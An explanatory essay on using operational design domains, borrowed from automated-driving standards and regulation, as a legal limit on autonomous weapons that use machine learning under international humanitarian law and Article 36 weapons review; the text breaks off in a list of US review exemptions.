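# Operational design domains as a legal safeguard for autonomous weapons

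## What an operational design domain is, and what the law asks of a weapon

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work, such as the roads, weather, hours of the day and speeds. The idea comes from automated driving, where manufacturers and regulators needed a common way to write down what a given system can and cannot do. Armed forces now have a similar problem as they bring artificial intelligence into the selection of targets, because a weapon that recognises tanks well in one landscape may recognise them badly in another. One proposal for upholding the law of armed conflict is therefore to set the same kind of limits on these weapons, so that a state tests, approves and uses each of them only in stated places, at stated times and against stated targets.

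### Operating conditions on the road

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the engineering association SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. The taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere (Level 5). It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which" a system, or one feature of a system, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions may include geography, the environment, the time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle that operates only within a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

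A motorway system that reached the public shows what an ODD looks like in practice. In June 2023 California gave Mercedes-Benz a permit to offer DRIVE PILOT, a Level 3 system, which means that the car does all of the driving under certain conditions while a person stays behind the wheel, ready to take over. According to the California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle department, DRIVE PILOT works only on highways, in daylight, at speeds up to 40 miles per hour. The permit rules out city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. It also rules out any other weather that impairs the system, which is less a limit than a catch-all, since a driver cannot apply it without knowing which weather that is. To get such a permit a manufacturer has to identify the ODD and describe the common conditions in which its vehicle could not operate. (Mercedes has since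 left DRIVE PILOT out of the 2026 S-Class for the US market, as WardsAuto reported.)

An ODD describes a vehicle's design, so it does not change with the conditions the vehicle actually meets. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate terms for those conditions. ISO's draft standard, *Road Vehicles* (2022), distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions that a vehicle may meet where its owner deploys it, and from the "current operational domain", the conditions around it at this moment. If thick fog settles on Interstate 15, DRIVE PILOT's ODD stays the same, but the current operational domain moves outside it, which engineers call an ODD exit.

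The draft acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover every circumstance in the place of deployment. It concludes that the boundary has to be objective, so that people and software can tell which side of it they are on, and that the vehicle needs a built-in response for when it crosses. A brief change in conditions does not always count as a crossing. In one SAE International example, a system that needs visible lane lines loses them for a short stretch and steers by its digital map and the car ahead until they reappear. When the lines disappear again for longer, it asks the driver to take over. A manufacturer can write that tolerance into the boundary itself, for instance by allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain.

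Engineers call the response to leaving the operational design domain, or to a serious fault, the fallback. At Level 3, a person is responsible for the fallback. The system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person either resumes driving or brings the vehicle to a safe halt. At Level 4, the system must perform the fallback itself. A driverless vehicle that develops a fault in a city centre might switch on its hazard lights, steer to the side of the road, park and summon help. It has then reached a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A vehicle may reach this condition by stopping in its lane, pulling off the road or driving back to its depot. This approach works because a stationary car is usually safer than one driving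 on in conditions it cannot handle, but a munition already in the air may have no equivalent safe state.

Two standards define terms for writing an ODD. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the earlier one, PAS 1883, in August 2020, with Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick as technical author. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) divides the attributes of an ODD into three groups: scenery, meaning everything that does not move, such as junctions, lane markings and road surface; environmental conditions, such as wind, rain, light and radio connectivity; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Each group is divided further, often by numerical thresholds. Rain is light below 2.5 millimetres per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and a cloudburst above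 that. Anyone who states a rainfall limit must also state the period and area over which it is averaged, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. Limits may depend on one another, as when a vehicle may travel at 70 miles per hour in the dry but only 40 in rain. A trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park used the taxonomy to allow its vehicles into shared pedestrian space by day and night, in winds up to 15 metres per second and rain up to 10 millimetres per hour.

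ISO 34503, the international successor to PAS 1883, appeared in August 2023, and BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to using it. Under a drafting rule in the ISO draft, listing a broad attribute includes everything beneath it. An ODD that permits "rain" without qualification therefore permits a cloudburst, and a maker whose system can manage only light rain has to specify light rain. The published standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), doesn't cover how to test a system against the attributes or what monitoring them requires. A well-written ODD is therefore a claim in a standard form, and the evidence for whether it is true has to come from elsewhere.

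### Why a learned model needs limits

Every machine works badly in some conditions. The problem is more serious for a model trained on data, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. To build a model that recognises armoured vehicles, engineers collect thousands of images, label them, and let an algorithm adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The finished model relies on whatever patterns in the images helped it match the labels, which may include the season or the soil in the photographs as well as features of the vehicles. Engineers cannot work out the model's behaviour from its numbers as they might from the code of a short program, so they rely on testing it with images it was not trained on.

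The resulting score is an average over the conditions in the test. If a test contains several conditions, then

overall accuracy = the sum, over all conditions, of (share of test images in that condition) × (accuracy in that condition).

Suppose nine tenths of the test images show vehicles in full daylight, where the model is right 98% of the time, and one tenth show them at dusk, where it is right 60% of the time. Its overall score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60, or 94.2%. If an army then uses the model on a mission that takes place entirely at dusk, its accuracy falls to 60% because the mix of conditions has changed, even though the software is the same.

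This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which engineers trained and tested a model and the data it receives in use. The dusk mission is the milder kind, because a tester who had recorded the scores separately could have predicted the result. Snow would be worse if the test included none, because the formula would have no score for it and the 94.2% would not show how well the model performs in a snowy field. The model might still do well there, since learned models often carry over to conditions somewhat unlike their training data. An operating limit therefore marks where the evidence ends, and does not predict that the system will fail beyond it.

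Khastgir's list for road vehicles includes animals on the carriageway, mirages and volcanic ash, but not people who set out to deceive the vehicle. In war, such people are normal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, addresses this problem in a position paper first published in October 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The paper concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict, because hacking, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor), deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons are more common in war than in peacetime. An enemy who paints, hides or imitates vehicles can deliberately cause a distribution shift, even in full daylight and in the place where the tests went well.

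### Autonomous weapons

Most governments and organisations that have defined an autonomous weapon use a definition close to that of the US Department of Defense: a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and count the ICRC and Human Rights Watch among those who share it. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radio emissions. The weapon applies force when these measurements match a stored description of a kind of target, which the ICRC calls a target profile. The person does not choose the individual object the weapon will strike, and probably does not know exactly when or where it will strike.

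The words "select and engage" determine which weapons this definition covers. A drone that finds its own way to a target an operator has chosen is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is software that recommends targets to an officer. A landmine is one, because it attacks whatever sets it off. So are the close-in guns that ships use against incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until something below matches the target profile. Lundgren and Wood think the definition is too broad for many purposes and want people to add qualifiers to suit the system in question. The qualifier that matters for operating limits is how the weapon recognises its targets. A learned weapon is an autonomous weapon that relies on a model trained from data to recognise or select targets. The argument about test scores applies in full to learned weapons.

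Operating limits make sense mainly for models that developers freeze before testing. Some models could keep learning after activation, so the model in use would no longer be exactly the one engineers tested. Lundgren and Wood judge that such a system almost certainly could not undergo the testing that armed forces need before they field a weapon. The ICRC goes further and regards a weapon as likely to be unlawful in itself if its functioning can change during an attack in ways its user did not foresee.

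Armed forces already keep most autonomous weapons within informal limits. The ICRC says that militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and their effects on civilians led states to write special treaties about them. The ICRC worries that the limits on other autonomous weapons are now loosening, as designers add artificial intelligence and widen the range of targets and situations in which the weapons can be used.

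### Four legal duties that depend on foresight

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, does not mention autonomous weapons by name, but its general rules apply to them as they do to any other weapon. The main text here is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it, but the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the protocol.

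Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 of the protocol forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, which include those that attackers do not or cannot direct at a specific military objective and those whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. An object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets this test, while a civilian van that soldiers have borrowed to reach the front meets it only while they are using it. People can change status even faster, since a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection within seconds.

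Distinction requires someone who fires at a target in view to judge that target, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to forecast everything that might trigger it. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack when a commander activates such a weapon against enemy troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It considers it equally indiscriminate to activate the weapon without knowing what else could trigger it in the circumstances, which it likens to firing blind. A commander who sends a weapon that relies on machine learning into conditions in which nobody has tested it is in much the same position, however well it scored elsewhere.

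Proportionality limits the harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target. The same Article 51 prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander has to weigh the harm against the advantage before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable then. How many civilians a strike on a radar truck will kill depends on whether the truck is in a field or beside a market, and on whether it is market day. The value of destroying the truck also changes as the battle moves on. If the weapon determines where and when to strike, the commander has to estimate the harm and the advantage for every place and time at which it might strike. A commander can do that for ten minutes over a stretch of empty sea, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for ten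 hours over a town.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods with a view to avoiding civilian harm, or at least minimizing it, and give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also call off or pause an attack once it is clear that they have chosen a non-military target or that the harm would be excessive. The word "feasible" ties these duties to what people can do at the time. How useful it is to verify a target before activating the weapon depends on how well the user knows what the weapon will later mistake for a target. To cancel an attack, a person or system must be able to notice that the facts have changed while there is still time to act.

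The remaining duty, legal review, begins long before any battle. Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The review covers the weapon and the ways the state expects to use it, whereas the other three rules govern particular attacks. A central question is whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and the ICRC's test is whether forces can use it lawfully in all of the normal or expected circumstances of its use. To answer that, reviewers need a statement of those circumstances and evidence of how the weapon behaves in them. They can rely on ballistics and long experience when reviewing a shell, but for a weapon that relies on machine learning they have test results, which hold for conditions like those of the test.

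How much foresight the rules require depends partly on when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, which lawyers have not settled. Everything the weapon does after activation could count as a single attack, or each attack could begin when an object triggers a strike. The ICRC acknowledges the disagreement but holds that each engagement is a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. It reasons that the law requires humans to make the legal judgements, and activation is the last point at which a human is certain to make one. On this view, a commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings, which limit what can happen. Anyone who dates the attack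 differently must still explain who makes the legal assessment once the weapon is operating on its own.

The proposal is to use the ODD to supply those constraints. When approving a learned weapon, a state would write down an operating envelope, the weapon's equivalent of an ODD, listing the places, times, targets and other conditions in which its forces may use it. The state would test the weapon inside that envelope and approve it only for use there. The weapon would have some means to detect when actual conditions no longer match the envelope, and would then break off or refer the decision to an operator, much as a car alerts its driver to take over. Commanders would also have to refrain from activating the weapon outside the envelope, even when it is the best one available.

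## How operating limits have worked in automated driving

Carmakers and regulators have tried operating limits on public roads for several years. The results have been mixed, and have depended largely on whether the vehicle enforces its own limits or leaves that to the driver.

### UN Regulation 157

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the talks in which governments agree on common technical rules for vehicles. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) took effect on 22 January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates within its lane while the driver looks away from the road. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation, and the United States is not one of them.

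The original version allowed little more than driving in a motorway traffic jam. The system could operate only at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A driver had to be seated, belted and available to take over.

The car has to enforce these conditions. The system must not switch on unless all of them are met, so a driver cannot activate it on a village street. If a condition lapses during the journey, the car must prompt the driver to take over. It must normally allow at least ten seconds for a response, and it must stop if the driver does not respond.

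In June 2022 governments adopted a proposal to raise the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records, and the amended *UN Regulation No. 157* took effect on 4 January 2023. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same deceleration a car needs about 4.7 times the distance to stop from 130 km/h as from 60. The proposal also added provisions on changing lanes, the manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop, responding to emergency vehicles and collecting data. Attaching new duties to a higher limit is a sensible precedent, although it shows how regulators intended the system to work and not how safely it worked.

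### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system: it steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering function for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but for years the car did not prevent drivers from using it on other roads.

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot order a recall, recommended in 2017 that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. After a very similar death in Florida in 2019, the board listed Tesla's failure to do so among the contributing causes.

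The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which does have power over recalls, began its own investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. Its closing analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators set aside 377 because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, and 14 people died. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road, the sort of condition that an operational design domain normally covers.

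In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could time the hazard, the driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. In one of the fatal crashes, in July 2023 near Warrenton, Virginia, a Tesla at highway speed struck the side of a turning tractor-trailer on a rural highway with cross traffic. The circumstances were much the same as in the first Florida crash seven years earlier. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a "weak driver engagement system with Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". A manufacturer might manage with one strong safeguard, either tight operating limits or a system that keeps drivers alert, but neither of Tesla's was strong.

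In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles and sent them a software update. The update, as described in the recall text quoted by Teslarati, included measures for drivers who used Autopilot's steering function outside controlled-access highways, and eventual suspension for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla therefore assumed that people would keep using Autopilot on roads for which it was not intended.

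NHTSA doubted that this was enough. On the day it published the closing analysis, it opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), because of crashes after the update and its own preliminary tests of updated cars. The inquiry lists 20 crashes, and its scope includes use in "environments the system is not designed for". Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse it. By the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated nearly 99% of the cars. That figure counts installations and doesn't measure how many drivers had the optional part switched on.

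A later investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also requires a driver to supervise it. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) stepped up an inquiry into about 3.2 million vehicles with FSD after nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, fog or dust may have blinded the cameras. The alleged defect is that the software failed to detect the loss of visibility and warn the driver, which in ODD terms means that the car left its ODD without detecting that it had. In July the agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla, among other things, which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise at all, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver getting a warning. Anyone approving a weapon that relies on machine learning could ask its maker nearly the same questions.

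### The Cruise collision

A Level 4 car's fallback can itself do harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her too, and its fallback then moved it forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with injuries.

Cruise later said the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition can make sense after a side impact, but here the woman was under the car, which dragged her 20 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent traced the decision to three errors: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Without these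 errors, it would have made an emergency stop.

None of these errors involved leaving an approved street or driving at the wrong hour, so a tighter ODD would not obviously have helped. The fallback relied on the same sensors and software that had just misinterpreted the collision. A fallback is least reliable when the system has misinterpreted its surroundings, which is often when it is needed.

Cruise then handled its regulators badly. It tried to show them a video that included the dragging, but transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff still "did not verbally point out these facts". ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* also quotes the firm's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024)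 points out that Cruise and General Motors were both clients of the firm. He also notes that a written report from Cruise to NHTSA did mention the dragging. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver.

### Driverless services in 2025 and 2026

A manufacturer such as Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, must apply again to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to extend its operational design domain (ODD) to a larger area of the state, and must wait for approval before entering the new area. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026) describes this procedure and the commission's own, which covers the safety of paying passengers. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports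 that the state's 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy ordinary cars.

| Date | Change to Waymo's domain in California | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | State |
| January 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula added | State |
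| March 2025 | More of the Peninsula added, including San José | State |
| November 2025 | More of Northern and Southern California added, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | State |
| April 2026 | Times and places with a raised risk of flooded, higher-speed roads excluded | Waymo |
| By June 2026 | Freeway driving restricted after incidents around construction zones | Waymo |
| November 2026 | Freeways excluded | State |

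The DMV approved the larger area and the new vehicle on 21 November 2025, but the utilities commission did not approve the matching passenger plan until 14 August 2026. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled taxis could block its trolley tracks, and cited a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. Commission staff replied that road safety was a matter for the DMV.

Waymo could narrow the domain much faster. On 20 April 2026 it began keeping its cars away from roads that might flood, through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps, according to a recall report (NHTSA, 2026). Restricting the domain let the company act on the danger while it was still developing a software remedy for the underlying fault.

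Freeways proved harder for Waymo, which had opened them to passengers in November 2025 (James 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). By June 2026 its cars had entered construction zones, and it restricted freeway driving and began a recall, which a second NHTSA report (2026) describes. Freeway rides later resumed, and more incidents followed. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Within a week Waymo had stopped freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The ban is much broader than the problem, but a car can reliably tell whether it is on a freeway. It cannot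 follow a rule to stay out of work zones if it cannot reliably recognise them, and construction crews set up and move their cones from one night to the next.

A software fix may also fail. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. NHTSA is now examining 2,895 vehicles to see whether the update worked, and most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

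Waymo's overall safety figures are nevertheless very good. By its own count, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

The comparison uses police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the cities where Waymo operates. Waymo weights these data towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly one third of injury crashes that go unreported. The human benchmark varies widely by city, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo (2026) says its results held up as it moved into new surroundings such as Atlanta. But the human benchmark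 leaves out freeways, so the company's best evidence does not cover the roads from which California has just removed its cars. An excellent average over millions of ordinary miles can also hide the mishandling of school buses, just as a good overall test score can hide poor performance at dusk.

Other services have much less of a record. Tesla began commercial rides in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and plans to add vehicles and locations gradually. NHTSA is auditing how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

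### From roads to battlefields

Some of this experience should carry over to weapons. The contrast between Regulation 157 and Autopilot suggests that designing a weapon so that it will not arm outside its approved area is a better safeguard than instructing soldiers not to use it there. An armed force could start with narrow operating limits and widen them as evidence comes in. It could also follow California in choosing crude limits that the machine can detect over precise ones that it cannot. Under the state's 2026 rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). A commander might declare a similar zone around a hospital or along a ceasefire line, provided that the radio link to the weapon survives jamming.

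A battlefield, however, is a much harder setting for operating limits than a road. Waymo could exclude flood-prone roads because it had maps and reliable weather reports. In a war, shelling destroys landmarks, front lines move and civilians flee along routes that no map shows. Road users follow shared rules and nearly all of them want to avoid a collision, whereas an enemy may try to push a weapon outside its limits without the weapon detecting it. A car, unlike a munition in flight, can usually stop, although the Cruise case shows that stopping well takes judgement.

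Armies will also have much less evidence than Waymo, which drove 271 million miles in a handful of cities on ordinary days. At the human benchmark rate, that distance would produce about 58 serious crashes. No armed force will use a learned weapon nearly as often under comparable conditions, and there is no equivalent of police crash records for how often soldiers misidentify targets.

Regulators learn about failures on the road because federal rules require companies to report crashes, but the information they get is incomplete. Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The public gets even less information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) had to rely on redacted federal files. After a strike by an autonomous weapon, the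 weapon may have destroyed its own sensors, the surviving witnesses may be in enemy territory, and the armed force that fired it will probably classify any remaining records. California's DMV could take Waymo off the freeways because it was independent of the company and knew about the incidents, whereas Article 36 leaves the review of a new weapon to the state that wants to use it.

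## The legal basis for approving a weapon only under stated conditions

Existing law already allows states to approve a weapon for some conditions and forbid it in others. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state may not field a weapon whose use would always be unlawful, but if the use would be unlawful only in some circumstances, it may field the weapon and rule those circumstances out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the international lawyer Buchan (2026) treats ruling them out as part of the duty, holding that reviewers who find that the law restricts a weapon must identify the restriction and limit the weapon's use to match.

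Buchan gives the example of incendiary weapons, which are not generally banned. He holds that the rule against unnecessary suffering prevents forces from using them against people. A reviewer should therefore approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against structures and unoccupied vehicles. This operating envelope is very short, but it is demanding because the weapon would need some way to tell whether a vehicle is occupied.

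### Normal use and misuse

Reviewers examine a weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. A rifle does not fail its review because a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. A written operating envelope helps reviewers by setting out what use the state expects.

Conditional approval could become a loophole. A state might obtain approval for a narrowly described use, then dismiss any other use by its forces as misuse that the reviewers had no duty to consider. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to review a weapon's expected use. If an army is buying loitering munitions for a war in cities, a review that covers only open farmland omits the use everyone expects. Enemy deception doesn't count as misuse either, because the other side carries it out and any competent planner expects it.

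### What a reviewer may require of an AI weapon

Buchan thinks AI makes weapons harder to review because of opaque models, unrepresentative training data, systems that keep learning after testing, and enemies who hack or deceive the systems. A system may therefore do well in tests partly by luck, and an enemy might alter a school bus's appearance so that the software mistakes it for a military transport.

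He makes technical experts responsible for convincing the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, reviewers may have to restrict the weapon to defensive purposes, limit it to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control throughout its use. If such measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may conclude that the state cannot lawfully field the weapon.

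Limiting a weapon to stable environments comes closest to an ODD. Restricting it to defence helps less directly, by narrowing the area and the kinds of target, but a weapon guarding a harbour must still tell an attacking drone boat from a fishing boat. A weapon under direct human control throughout is no longer autonomous, so a reviewer who requires such control has in effect refused to approve the autonomous mode.

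Buchan also describes an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects and engages its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when driving slowly over stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. He proposes that the reviewer give commanders a checklist to help them deploy the vehicle only in conditions where it can comply with the principle of distinction.

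The checklist divides the work between reviewers and commanders because they know different things. Reviewers have the test results, which a commander in the field has probably never read. The commander might know whether a particular road will be full of refugees on a given day, which reviewers do not. Distinction, proportionality and precautions all depend on such facts, so a review carried out years earlier cannot settle whether an attack will be lawful. Reviewers can still show commanders where the weapon makes these rules harder to obey.

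How firmly a review's result binds anyone depends on its form. In a guide that Buchan quotes, the ICRC advises reviewers to attach "conditions or comments" to an approval and to build them into the weapon's operating procedures or the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may use force. Soldiers must obey a condition written into those orders, whereas a comment is only information that a busy commander may set aside. Australia's formula, under which a weapon is generally lawful subject to certain "employment considerations", could be read as imposing conditions or as offering comments, and so could Buchan's checklist. The proposal for operating envelopes needs binding conditions. Article 36 permits them but does not require them, and the treaty leaves the method of review to each state.

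Article 36 also does not prescribe who should conduct the review. A state may use a standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander could review complex AI, because the reviewer must understand how engineers trained and tested the system and have access to those engineers. A state that buys weapons abroad must also do its own review, and may not simply rely on the seller's assurances or another government's conclusion. This matters a good deal for a weapon that uses machine learning, because its maker may have tested it in terrain quite unlike the buyer's.

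### Who is bound by Article 36

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews of new weapons. Others may conduct them in secret, but many parties probably don't conduct them at all.

Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the protocol have the same duty under customary law. Custom arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, little practice remains to show what states would do without it, a problem known as the Baxter paradox. The practice of the remaining states therefore carries special weight, and here it is evidence against a customary rule. Among non-parties, only the United States and Israel are known to review their weapons. The United States does so as policy and has stated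 that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises legal reviews but does not accept that it must conduct them.

Buchan finds another basis in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. He argues that a state could hardly do that if it gave its forces a weapon without checking whether they could use it lawfully. The ICRC takes a similar view. The argument is plausible, and it would cover the United States and Israel, which have joined the conventions themselves. But it supports a narrower duty than Article 36 does, which is to check a weapon against the law of armed conflict before fielding it. Article 36 applies from the moment a state begins to study a weapon, and extends to human rights law and any other international law that binds the state.

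Even where the duty is clear, outsiders can rarely tell how well a state has performed it. States usually keep their reviews secret, so neither the public nor an ally can see what conditions the reviewers imposed. France has suggested that states exchange information about their review procedures, but this would not reveal the limits on any particular weapon.

### The British policy on AI in defence

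The United Kingdom has joined the protocol, and its armed forces also have a policy that uses terms from automated driving. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers everything from personnel software to weapons. It requires teams to define the operating context of an AI component, tell operators what that context is, and constrain the system's behaviour. The constraints may be geospatial, temporal or functional, which for a weapon could mean a boundary on the map, a time limit and a setting that allows it to engage vehicles but not people.

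JSP 936 describes the approved ODD as the environment in which the AI "has been demonstrated as achieving acceptable performance". SAE International's definition for road vehicles refers to the conditions a system is designed for, which a manufacturer can simply declare. The British wording requires evidence, so a weapon designed for snow but never tested in it would not have snow in its approved ODD. The policy also acknowledges that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its ODD or guarantee that it will be free of errors inside it.

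When the armed forces buy a robotic or autonomous system from the civilian sector, teams must identify the "military delta" in the ODD, meaning the difference between the conditions the system was designed for and those it will meet in military use, and test how much performance drops. Suppose an army buys a delivery robot developed for British suburbs and wants it to carry ammunition. The delta might include rubble, smoke, unlit streets and jammed satellite navigation. It would certainly include people who want to stop the robot, and the ministry says hostile action deserves particular attention.

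The ministry can tailor these requirements where a project cannot meet them, as long as it assesses and manages the added risk. JSP 936's covering note calls much of the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Applications that involve physical force receive special attention, and those with the most serious ethical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary (one of its most senior civil servants) or, exceptionally, to ministers. JSP 936 does not make the approved ODD a condition of the Article 36 review, but a reviewer could easily make it one.

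### How the United States approves autonomous weapons

American policy ties approvals to much the same things as an ODD, though it does not use the term. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive, an approval applies to particular algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. A substantial change in any of these can take a weapon outside the approval. The countermeasures are an important addition, because a carmaker describing the limits of its vehicle has no reason to list the tricks an opponent might try. American officials are supposed to know which countermeasures the developers have planned for.

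The directive requires most autonomous weapons to pass a senior review twice, once before formal development begins and again before fielding. The first review requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

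At the first review, officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon can keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it cannot. They need a preliminary legal review and a test plan that includes possible enemy action. By the second review, the developers must have carried out the tests under realistic conditions, the lawyers must have finished the legal review, and a monitoring regime must be in place to detect changes in the environment.

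The directive sets no numerical standard for passing. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and makes clear that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. This definition is reasonable, but it leaves the three officials to decide what is acceptable, and they do not have to publish their decision.

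Weapons in the following categories do not need a senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.
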